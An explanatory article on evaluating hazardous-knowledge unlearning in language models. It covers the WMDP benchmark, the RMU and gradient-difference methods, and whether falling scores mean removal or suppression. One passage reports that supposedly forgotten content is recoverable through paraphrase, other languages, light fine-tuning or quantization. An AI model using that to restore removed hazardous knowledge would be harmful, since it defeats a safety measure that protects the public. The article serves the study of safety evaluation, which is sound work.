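# When unlearning is trained on documents and scored on separate questions

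## How hazardous-knowledge unlearning is trained and scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. The models here are large language models, which pick up many facts as they learn from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers may want to remove some of those facts because a person asks for the removal of their private data, a publisher objects that a model can recite its books, or the model knows things about pathogens or computer intrusion that would help an attacker. This last kind, hazardous knowledge, differs from the others because nobody can list the documents it came from, and that affects how people train and test for its removal.

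In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call unlearning exact when the altered model's parameters follow the same distribution as those of a model retrained without the unwanted records. This is a clear standard when those records are known, but retraining a large model for every request takes far too much compute. The standard hardly applies to hazardous knowledge, since a fact or a skill may derive from records that nobody has identified. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget dataset chosen for convenience can leave out records that contributed to the knowledge being removed.

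Developers instead give the model a short round of extra training on two bodies of text. The forget corpus defines what the model should lose, and the retain corpus is text on which its behavior should stay the same. To make a model forget beekeeping, for example, a developer might use a few thousand articles from beekeeping journals as the forget corpus and a slice of Wikipedia as the retain corpus. Training lowers a single number, the loss, which has two parts. One part falls as the model gets worse at handling the beekeeping articles, and the other rises if its behavior on the Wikipedia text changes. Much of the difference between methods is in the first part.

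An examiner writes a separate set of questions, the hazard questions, and the developer counts a fall in the model's accuracy on them as forgetting. Nobody checks whether the model can still recite the journals.

### How a four-choice question gets its mark

A harmless example is the question "At about what temperature does beeswax melt?", with 43, 63, 83 and 103 °C as options A to D. The testing program shows the model the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Before a language model emits a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely. The program compares only the logits for A, B, C and D, and takes the letter with the highest one as the model's answer. The model gets the mark if that letter is the correct answer, B.

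The model writes nothing in this procedure, so it cannot decline, hedge or say that it does not know. The largest of the four numbers always counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 62.5%. A model so damaged that it always picks A would also score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Researchers therefore report the hazard score together with a score for what the model should have kept, usually MMLU, a four-choice test over 57 school and professional subjects.

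### The WMDP questions and their documents

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* with 3,668 four-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biosecurity, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemical security. Some older papers give the total as 4,157, which was the count in the first release, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

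Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, the steps run from the idea for an attack through a cycle of designing, building and testing. In cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The writers considered what an attacker would need to know at each step, and at least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

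WMDP doesn't ask for the most dangerous facts, because a public list of them would help the people it was meant to hinder. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, acutely hazardous detail that must stay out of any public dataset, and a middle band of precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous detail, which WMDP tests. Experts flagged questions they thought too sensitive, two further experts cross-checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped review the release against US export controls. The score is an indirect measure because it uses these questions as a proxy for more hazardous knowledge and treats a lower score as a sign that this knowledge has been removed.

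The forget corpora were built in two different ways. For biology, Li and colleagues collected the papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, that the question writers had used to write the questions. The questions themselves do not appear in those papers.

Cybersecurity had no such shared source. The team searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for about twenty key phrases on offensive security, then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, rate each passage from 0 (no technical content on offensive practice) to 10 (very detailed technical content). Only passages rated 9 or higher went into the corpus. The team prompted the model to look for procedural detail and clear instructions, and to mark down licenses, textbooks and general resources that lacked them. The filter did not check whether a passage contained the answer to any particular question, and many of the cyber answers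 are missing from the corpus.

The cyber questions widen the gap between the training documents and the test questions. By the benchmark's breakdown, 881 of the 1,987 cyber questions involve reviewing assembly code, reviewing functions or dissecting network packets. These questions test whether a model can read technical material, which is closer to a skill than to a fact stated in a document.

The team also built a retain corpus for each subject, using biology papers from outside the hazardous topics and GitHub text found with search terms such as "databases" and "operating systems". The published runs instead use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because the team's method worked better when the retain text looked nothing like the forget text. Similar text apparently retaught the model what it was supposed to lose. Li and colleagues still released the subject-specific sets and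 encouraged others to try them.

Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit of removing that knowledge would outweigh the loss of general ability. They use the 408 chemistry questions only to measure hazardous knowledge.

### Two ways to make a model forget a document

Along with the questions came a method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations. As a model reads a passage, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU picks one fairly early layer and spoils the vectors there whenever the text resembles the forget corpus. The forget loss is

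$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget corpus, $x_f$ is a passage drawn from it, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in that passage, and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the vector that the model under training produces for $t$ at the chosen layer. $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector in a random direction, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and $c$ sets how far along that direction the target point lies. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between two vectors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages. Training moves the vector for every token of every forget passage toward the same arbitrary point.

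The retain loss holds everything else in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$D_{\text{retain}}$, $x_r$ and $L_r$ are the retain corpus, a passage from it and that passage's length in tokens. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the vector that an untouched copy of the original model produces for the same token at the same layer. The loss is zero so long as the two copies agree. Training minimizes the weighted sum

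$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much retention counts. For Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. They changed weights in three layers only (the chosen one and the two before it), and they searched over runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates. To remove biology and cybersecurity together they alternated, one update on each in turn. As training goes, this is very light.

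This makes a model fail an exam because the later layers have learned to read ordinary vectors and now receive large, uninformative ones. Li and colleagues found that the effect comes from the size of the displaced vectors. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's, and a random direction worked equally well. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation, in which vectors steered to a random point make the logits downstream more random. This lowers the model's confidence in any token and yields wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also reports that the forget loss fails to converge when the model's own vectors are already longer than $c$, which happens in the middle and later layers. A run that forgets nothing may therefore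 have its $c$ set too low for its layer.

The formula has no term for facts, questions or answers. It averages over all tokens, so the word "the" in a beekeeping article gets the same push as the melting point of beeswax. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the forget loss algebraically into two terms, one that moves the average vector to the target and one that squeezes all the vectors together. If every token arrives at the same point, the later layers cannot distinguish one forget passage from another. Any selectivity has to come from the retain corpus, and general Wikipedia text contains little that separates hazardous virology from introductory virology. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions did fall sharply.

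The other common method, gradient difference, works on the model's predictions instead of its activations. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give it as the plain difference of two prediction errors. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, add a weight, which makes it

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L(D_{\text{forget}};\theta) + \lambda\,L(D_{\text{retain}};\theta)$$

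where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L(D;\theta)$ for its average prediction error on a body of text $D$ (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next) and $\lambda$ for the importance of retention. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original version. Ordinary training lowers prediction error. The minus sign reverses that on the forget corpus, while the second term keeps ordinary training going on the retain corpus.

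RMU's forget loss reaches its minimum of zero when every vector matches the target, and at that point the forget loss stops changing the model. Gradient difference has no such minimum because it increases prediction error, which can grow without limit. Yang and colleagues note that the method tends to overshoot and distort the model's ordinary responses. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes through the forget data, even when training included retain data.

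### The 2024 results

Later papers still compare their results with the early ones that made RMU the method to beat. Each cell below gives percent accuracy before and after Li and colleagues applied RMU with the biology and cyber corpora.

| Model | Biology | Cyber | Chemistry (not targeted) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
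| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

On Zephyr-7B, the biology score fell by 32.5 points and the cyber score by 15.8, while MMLU fell by one point. The three rival methods did much worse. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered that score only to 43.8 and lowered MMLU by about seven points. LLMU lowered MMLU by more than 13 points and left biology at 59.5. The comparison may be partly unfair to SCRUB, because earlier work found that it performs poorly when most of the relevant training samples are unavailable, as they were here.

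"Near random" was the usual description of RMU's result, and it is roughly right. Blind guessing would score within about 2.4 points of 25% on the 1,273 biology questions 95% of the time, and within about 1.9 points on the 1,987 cyber questions. Zephyr's scores after RMU, 31.2 and 28.2, are both above those ranges, so the model kept a little of what the questions measure. The cyber score fell less partly because it started lower. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues tested as an upper bound, scored only 55.3 on the cyber questions.

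The chemistry column is an accidental control because its questions have the same four-choice format and nobody trained against them. Zephyr's chemistry score did not change, so it is hard to argue that RMU had broken the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Why the method never sees the questions

A developer who wanted only low WMDP scores could train on the questions, but Li and colleagues deliberately ruled this out. They wrote that, unlike people who work on privacy or copyright, they do not assume access to the questions because they want methods that generalize: "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples".

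In a privacy case, the unwanted material is specific, such as one person's record, and the job is done when that record is gone. The WMDP questions are stand-ins for a wider body of hazardous knowledge. A model that had forgotten only those 3,668 answers would score at chance but be about as dangerous as before. On this view, the test is valuable because the questions are kept separate from the training documents, so a low score can only come from forgetting that spread from the documents to something the method had not seen.

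Some evidence suggests that RMU's effect extended beyond the public questions. While writing the benchmark, the team removed 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these questions as on the public biology set, both before and after RMU. This supports using public questions as a proxy for more sensitive ones. It is weaker evidence that unlearning generalizes broadly, because the same writing process produced both sets.

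The training documents and test questions were also never completely separate. The biology corpus consists of the papers used to write the questions, and the cyber filter aimed for the passages most relevant to the cyber questions, so the people who assembled the documents knew what the test covered. The questions can also influence the model through tuning. In experiments on invented authors, Yang and colleagues found that the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the quality of the unlearned model first improved and then got worse. The loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop, and researchers try many settings and keep the run that tests best. If that test is WMDP, they have used its questions to choose the model, even though they never trained the model on them. Judging a reported score therefore requires knowing how many runs the researchers tried and which questions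 they used to choose among them.

### Benchmarks that close the gap, and one that leaves out the documents

Unlike WMDP, the TOFU benchmark from Maini and colleagues tests unlearning on the same questions used to train it. TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. The experimenter first trains a model on every pair, which ensures that the model has the knowledge and has it from no other source, and then uses the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors to make the model forget them. TOFU also allows a comparison that WMDP cannot, between the unlearned model and one that never trained on the forgotten authors.

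*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real documents, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, as forget corpora. The text was cut into excerpts, and GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs for each one, so every answer is in the forget corpus by construction. *MUSE* uses free-form answers rather than multiple-choice questions, and scores them by their word overlap with the correct answer.

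*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, gives the unlearning method only the target's name and the original model, with no forget corpus or retain corpus. The targets are 200 famous people. Jin and colleagues left out forget text because giving private or copyrighted text to a model a second time could leak it again, and because it is very hard to find every training document behind a well-known fact. The test uses 13,131 probes, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts. For methods that need documents, Jin and colleagues suggest having the original model write what it knows about the target and training on that text. Later work has not always followed this setup. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, uses 801 of the benchmark's own passages about ten of the people as its forget corpus.

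*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025), a software toolkit that runs several of these benchmarks in one framework, distinguishes fine-grained tasks, which remove particular training examples, from open-ended ones, which remove a broad concept or behavior. TOFU and MUSE are fine-grained, while WMDP and RWKU are open-ended. WMDP and RWKU also start from off-the-shelf models whose training text the experimenter did not choose. Unlike the other three, WMDP combines an open-ended goal with a fixed set of documents for unlearning.

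### Still the standard exam in 2026

These benchmarks and methods are still in use. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three dominant benchmarks for evaluating unlearning, and Yang and colleagues test on the same three. The original training setup has also changed little. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses the WMDP papers and documents as its forget corpus and Wikitext as its retain corpus, and includes RMU among its baselines. In its experiments, plain gradient ascent (gradient difference without its retain term) brought WMDP accuracy close to chance but also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, much as one would have expected in 2024.

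Also in November, Shkabrii and colleagues used the benchmark on a larger model, Llama-3-70B. Their method, PINT, is meant to make a model's internal vectors statistically independent of the tokens that come next in the forget text. It lowered cyber accuracy from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU by only 0.2 points. They set the WMDP target at 25%, reasoning that a model that has forgotten the material should do no better than guessing. Setting the target there assumes that the forget corpus covers the knowledge behind every question.

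*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) supplements WMDP with safe questions that are close to the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues also released a harmless version for practice, with forget corpora taken from openly licensed textbooks in physics, law and economics, and questions from the matching MMLU subjects. Its documents and questions are as separate as those in WMDP. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses these three subjects in its main experiments and reports results for what it calls the standard WMDP setting in an appendix.

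Yang and colleagues, Shkabrii and colleagues and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* all still run WMDP on Zephyr-7B, so readers can compare scores from late 2026 with scores from 2024. As a result, much of the evidence about hazardous-knowledge unlearning comes from a small, three-year-old model that could answer only about half of the biology questions without guessing, even before unlearning.

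## What a lower score can mean

Suppose a developer runs one of these methods on the beekeeping journals, and the model's accuracy on an examiner's beekeeping questions drops from 65% to 25%. Any of four changes could have produced that drop, and only one of them is forgetting in the ordinary sense.

Knowledge removal, which the word "unlearning" suggests, means that the tested facts are gone and that neither another form of question nor light retraining will recover them. Under topic suppression, the model fails on everything that resembles the subject, including material that was not in the forget corpus. Under format suppression, it fails on one form of question, such as four-choice questions, but still answers in another. General damage means that the model has become worse at everything, including the tested subject.

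When a model trained with RMU scores lower, topic suppression is a plausible explanation, because RMU treats every token of a forget passage alike. With gradient difference, general damage to the model is a plausible explanation, because the method tends to push unlearning too far.

### Two hundred questions about bees

Say the exam has 200 four-choice questions. The forget corpus contains the answers to 100 of them, the covered questions. The other 100 are about beekeeping facts that appear nowhere in the corpus. Before unlearning, the model scores 65% on each half, the expected score if it has learned the answers to about 53 questions in each half and guesses the rest.

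Method A removes exactly the facts in the papers. The model can now only guess on the covered half, where it gets 25 right. It still gets 65 right on the other half, for a total of 90 out of 200, or 45%. Method B makes the model fail on anything to do with bees, so it gets 25 right in each half, or 25% overall. If neither method affects MMLU, a benchmark that rewards low hazard scores ranks B first. But A removed what it was supposed to remove, and it could score below 45% only by destroying knowledge that wasn't in the forget corpus.

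Some published scoring rules have this effect. *EvoMU* (2026) reports forgetting as one minus accuracy, which would give A 0.55 and B 0.75. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures the share of the drop from starting accuracy to 25% that a method achieves, so B would get full marks and A half marks. Its appendix acknowledges that a model retrained without the hazardous text would likely score 25% or higher, and therefore treats the measure as a cautious underestimate of forgetting. For method A, it would underestimate forgetting by a factor of two.

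Even a score of 45% is ambiguous. A weak version of method B might lower the score on each half from 65% to 45%, giving it the same total as method A. Only separate scores for the two halves would show the difference.

### What each explanation predicts

Three more sets of questions help tell the explanations apart. The first contains harmless questions on the topic that the developer wants the model to keep answering, such as what bees gather from flowers. The second contains open-ended questions about the covered facts. The third is a four-choice quiz on an unrelated subject, here Roman history. The table gives the percent accuracy expected if each explanation applied alone.

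| Questions | Before | Knowledge removal | Topic suppression | Format suppression | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping facts in the forget corpus | 65 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Beekeeping facts outside it | 65 | 65 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless questions on bees | 80 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Facts in the corpus, asked without options | 53 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Four-choice questions on Roman history | 60 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 25 |

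The fourth row starts at 53 because a model can't gain marks by guessing when there are no options. (This assumes that it can produce every answer it could have picked out.)

A typical unlearning paper reports a combined score for the first two rows, plus MMLU, which serves as the last row. These scores can detect general damage but can't distinguish removal from topic suppression, because those two columns differ only in the second and third rows. In the 2024 RMU results, MMLU as a whole barely changed, so general damage was not the main cause of the lower scores. Scores fell sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which belong in the third row, and these drops suggest topic suppression.

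The table simplifies how real models behave. Format suppression may be limited to the target subject, so that the model fails four-choice questions about bees but not about Rome. In that case, only the fourth row distinguishes it from topic suppression. The unchanged chemistry score in the 2024 results is evidence against a general failure on four-choice questions, but not against this narrower failure. The removal column also simplifies, because facts depend on one another. Removing the melting point of beeswax from a model may also leave it unable to work out whether a comb would survive in a hot car, even if no paper in the corpus mentions cars.

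Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. One topic is the Challenger space shuttle disaster, broken down into 25 facts. Direct questions name the disaster and ask for a fact. Reverse questions give the fact and ask which event or shuttle it belongs to. Indirect questions leave out the name and identify the event by its context, such as its date. The model should still be able to answer the remaining questions, which cover facts about the shuttle unrelated to the accident, other subjects in the same sentence pattern, and general knowledge. The results below are for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after unlearning with direct questions only. The first three rows show the percentage of facts the model still gave in response to at least one phrasing, and the other rows show average accuracy.

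| Questions | Before | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster facts, direct | 92 | 0 | 4 |
| Disaster facts, direct or indirect | 92 | 12 | 80 |
| Disaster facts, reverse | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Same sentence pattern, unrelated subject | 36 | 6 | 34 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 84 |

Both methods lowered scores on the direct questions, but the other rows show that each failed in a different way. Gradient difference lowered every score, including general knowledge by 22 points, so much of its apparent forgetting is damage to the model as a whole. RMU left general knowledge almost intact, but the model could still recall most of the "forgotten" facts when the disaster wasn't named in the question, and it lost the harmless facts about the shuttle. Peleg and colleagues also found that RMU disrupted answers whenever "Challenger"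 was capitalized, but not when it was lowercase. An effect triggered by that one word would explain all the results in the RMU column.

This result comes from a single topic on a small model, each disaster fact is worth four points, and the training text was question-and-answer pairs instead of documents. The reverse questions are also weaker evidence than they look, and weaker than the indirect questions, because a question that describes a shuttle breaking apart gives much of the answer away. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the general worry that a test can supply the information it appears to detect in the model.

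In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) provide larger-scale evidence on the second and third rows. They extracted topics from the WMDP biology questions, retrieved Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, and used a language model to generate roughly 353,000 four-choice questions from the articles. They then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most on the questions closest to the hazardous topics and recovered with distance for nearly all methods. Earlier MMLU tests of the same methods had found minimal loss.

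That looks like topic suppression that weakens with distance from the topic, but scores on even the nearest Wikipedia questions fell much less than scores on the WMDP questions. Pure topic suppression would have lowered both about equally. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely in place. This may be too strong, because RMU in its standard setup never trains on the WMDP questions and so has no exact phrasings to suppress. The two question sets also differ in ways that affect low scores. About 82% of the correct answers in the Wikipedia set are B or C, and a broken model that always chose C would score 44% on it.

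### When the score hardly moves

The opposite error is also possible. Training might make the model very bad at continuing a beekeeping paper, with its abstract, citations and section headings, while its accuracy on the exam falls only from 65% to 63%. The model has learned to fail only on text that looks like a journal article, and the exam's short, plain questions don't. A developer who watched the training loss would report success, although anyone could still get the facts by asking for them. This is also format suppression, but here the model fails on the documents rather than the exam.

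Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how much forgetting carries over to questions in a different form from the training data. They trained models to forget famous people and recorded the probability the models gave to correct answers. Gradient ascent on plain text cut this probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20% on multiple-choice questions. By their explanation, training makes a birth year less likely because the year occurs in the forget text, but the letter A never occurs there as an answer, so the model can still use the letter to select the year. Training the model to refuse, with question-and-answer pairs, carried over even less. It cut the probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% on multiple-choice questions, so someone who used only the multiple-choice test would have concluded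 that refusal training did almost nothing.

A method that works can also leave the score nearly unchanged. If the corpus covered only 10 of the 200 beekeeping questions, exact removal would make the model miss about four more questions, and its score would again fall from 65% to 63%.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) appear to have run into this in *SHRED*. Their method finds the tokens in each forget document that the model finds hardest to predict, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms, and lowers the probability of only those tokens. On WMDP's cyber questions, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, compared with nearly 16 for RMU. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the poor match between the cyber corpus and the questions, since their method cannot target a concept that never appears in the documents. That explanation favors their own method, but its results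 elsewhere support it. On planted documents from the Hubble benchmark, the overlap between the model's continuations and the original text fell from 1.000 to 0.113, close to the 0.119 scored by a model that had never seen those documents.

### Should a fall on uncovered questions count as success?

Format suppression and general damage are failures under any view of unlearning. The dispute is about the second row of the beekeeping table, which covers facts about beekeeping that the corpus never mentioned.

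The case for counting their loss as success starts from the purpose of the exercise, which is to keep a model from helping an attacker. An attacker will not stick to the facts in someone's forget corpus. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, state this goal formally and set it beside the narrower one:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{domain}} = \{x \in \mathcal{D} \mid \phi(x) = q_{\text{dom}}\} \qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{instance}} = \{x \in \mathcal{D} \mid x = q_{\text{inst}}\}$$

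$\mathcal{D}$ is the model's original training data, and $\phi$ assigns each text $x$ to a subject. The first set contains every text on the chosen subject $q_{\text{dom}}$, and the second contains only a particular statement $q_{\text{inst}}$. The paper adds paraphrases to both sets. A beekeeping fact that the model learned from another source is in the first set but not in the second, so by the domain standard, method A completed only half of the unlearning.

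The next premise is that the questions are a good enough proxy for the real hazard that a model which loses the tested knowledge also loses much of the dangerous knowledge. This holds only if forgetting spreads beyond the documents. A method that removed only the listed facts would be of little use to Li and colleagues.

The weakest premise is that a low score indicates missing knowledge. Li and colleagues write that models with low WMDP scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". That inference is reasonable for an ordinary model, which has no particular tendency to fail questions it could answer, but much less safe for a model just trained to do badly on this kind of material. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", cites work in which paraphrases, other languages, a little extra training or even storing the weights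 at lower precision restored supposedly forgotten content. The field-wide goal therefore depends on the fourth row of the table as much as on the second.

What a lower score means also depends on the third row, the harmless questions. Li and colleagues want general biology and general computer security to survive, so suppressing the whole topic fails by their standard. They want scores to fall in the first two rows but not the third, and methods often lower the third as well. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found a statistically significant drop on adjacent knowledge after unlearning with LLMU, an early alternative to RMU. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They suggest giving everyday users the unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, the original.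 This would reduce the harm, though a biology student would probably still get the weaker model.

The case against is that a developer who claims to have removed particular knowledge from a model needs evidence about that knowledge. The forget corpus gave the method no information about the uncovered facts, so the method could not have singled them out for removal. If scores on the uncovered questions fall as far as scores on the covered ones, a single broader cause probably explains both, and even the fall on the covered questions becomes weaker evidence of removal. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that a forget score that appears to show deeper forgetting can come from broader disruption.

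*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) limits removal to taking identifiable pieces of data out of the training set and then training a new model. Removal in this sense cannot target a general ability that draws on many sources, such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule, so it cannot remove a hazardous field. The paper classes everything else as output suppression and gives WMDP as an example of how researchers test for it.

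The argument against removal also has a weakness, because a model does not store facts separately. Training on a paper about wax may degrade what the model knows about hive temperature too. The model could then lose facts the documents don't cover without learning to fail whenever the topic is bees. So a lower score on uncovered questions neither establishes removal nor rules it out. The exam score alone cannot settle the matter, but asking the questions in other forms and lightly retraining the model would help.

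The two arguments are compatible because they concern different claims. Hu and colleagues keep WMDP as a measure of whether a model retains ability in a hazardous field, but deny that the cyber score measures whether the corpus's content was removed. That distinction seems right, and problems arise when someone cites one score in support of both claims.

### Which claim each user needs

A developer who serves a model through an API, without giving customers its weights, mostly needs the field-wide claim. It matters little whether the facts remain in the weights if no customer can reach them. Coverage matters less to this developer than rephrased questions and harmless questions on the topic. But if customers can fine-tune the model, or the developer publishes the weights, suppression that a little retraining undoes is poor protection, and the developer needs evidence of removal.

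What a regulator needs depends on the rule. Bogen and colleagues argue that if a law requires the removal of particular training data, suppressing the model's answers would probably not satisfy it. On that view, a low score would not help. Other rules may accept suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results in the relevant countries, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. A rule about dangerous assistance from AI models would more naturally accept suppression, since its purpose is to limit what users can obtain.

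A regulator should ask for more than a hazard score and an MMLU score. In their survey, Xu and colleagues want evaluators to set limits on three things before judging a result: how much of the target remains, how much general ability is lost, and how much else has changed. The hazard and MMLU scores address the first two. Measuring the third requires questions on the same topic that the model should still be able to answer.

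A researcher comparing methods has to choose the claim first, because the ranking can depend on it. If the claim is removal, method A beats method B. Supporting that claim requires separate scores for covered and uncovered questions, with the same forget corpus for every method. If the claim is that the whole field is unavailable, B can rank higher, but only if the model still answers the harmless questions well. Rinberg and colleagues similarly say of their own curves that similar losses at every distance from the target may be excessive damage in one application and acceptable suppression in another. Anyone who ranks methods by overall WMDP accuracy has in effect chosen the field-wide claim, and should also report results on harmless questions from the same field.

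## Checking whether the forget documents contain the answers

To score covered and uncovered questions separately, an auditor first has to find out which answers the forget corpus contains. Coverage is the share of answers it contains. In the beekeeping example, coverage was 50% by assumption, but for a real benchmark it has to be measured, and the corpora are too large to read through. The WMDP cyber corpus has 1,000 documents of about 8,000 tokens each, and the biology corpus has 24,453 documents.

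### Measuring coverage

The auditor draws a random sample of the hazard questions and looks for each answer in the forget text used for training, which can be much shorter than the released corpus. When Li and colleagues ran LLMU, an alternative to RMU, they cut each training sample to 200 characters, or about two sentences. This probably removed most of the answers in the papers.

Keyword search takes the least effort, but it can match documents that don't contain the answer and miss documents that do. Suppose the beekeeping exam asks what bees use to seal cracks in the hive, and the answer is propolis. A search for "propolis" finds every article that mentions it, including one about toothpaste. If another question asks for the melting point of beeswax, a search for "63 °C" misses an article that gives it as 145 °F.

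Stricter matching still returns many documents that don't help answer the question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted a document as relevant to a trivia question only if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They took 300 random questions and read one relevant document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% contained none.

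The next step is to retrieve candidate passages by meaning. A search program splits the corpus into passages, ranks them by similarity to the question and its correct answer, and returns the top ten or twenty. It should search the whole corpus, because keyword matches can miss paraphrases. It will still miss some answers, and the auditor can estimate how many by testing it on questions whose source is known.

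For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a set of questions that could be used to test the search program. They gave a language model 1,000 abstracts from the biology forget corpus and had it write multiple-choice questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract and hard without it. If the program returned the right abstract for 900 of 1,000 such questions, it would be missing about a tenth of the answers.

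Someone then has to judge whether each passage answers its question. They can use the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which counts a passage as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The reader may combine facts stated in the passage but may not supply a connection the passage leaves out. For a coverage audit, the answer that follows from the passage must also be the one marked correct, because a passage can meet this definition and still be wrong.

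Language models can do much of the judging. On 115 difficult cases that people had labeled, Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the answer's text appeared in the passage. But the published rates imply that the model accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient passages. If a judge checked ten passages per question and made independent errors at that rate, it would wrongly count more than half of the uncovered questions as covered. The error rate on ordinary passages is probably lower, because these cases were chosen to be hard, but a person should still read every passage that the model accepts.

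Testing whether a model answers the question correctly when given the passage, instead of judging the passage itself, would overstate coverage. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passage was insufficient, partly because they already knew the answer.

The sample can be fairly small. If true coverage is 15%, a random sample of 200 questions will usually give an estimate within five percentage points of it, and a sample of 400 within three and a half. The sample does have to be drawn at random from all the questions, including those with no keyword match.

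### The SHRED audit

Hu and colleagues audited the two WMDP forget corpora in an appendix to their paper on SHRED, the method that lowers the probability of only the most informative tokens. They took every word of seven or more characters from each correct answer, dropped common function words, and checked whether any remaining word appeared in the corpus. They did the same with words from the questions.

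| Subject | Questions | A question word appears in the corpus | An answer word appears in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Cyber | 1,987 | 99.9% | 46.1% |

Hu and colleagues ignore the question column because words from the subject appear in almost any text about it. The answer column has the same problem to a lesser degree, so they read the first five cyber questions with a matching answer word, along with an excerpt from the matching document.

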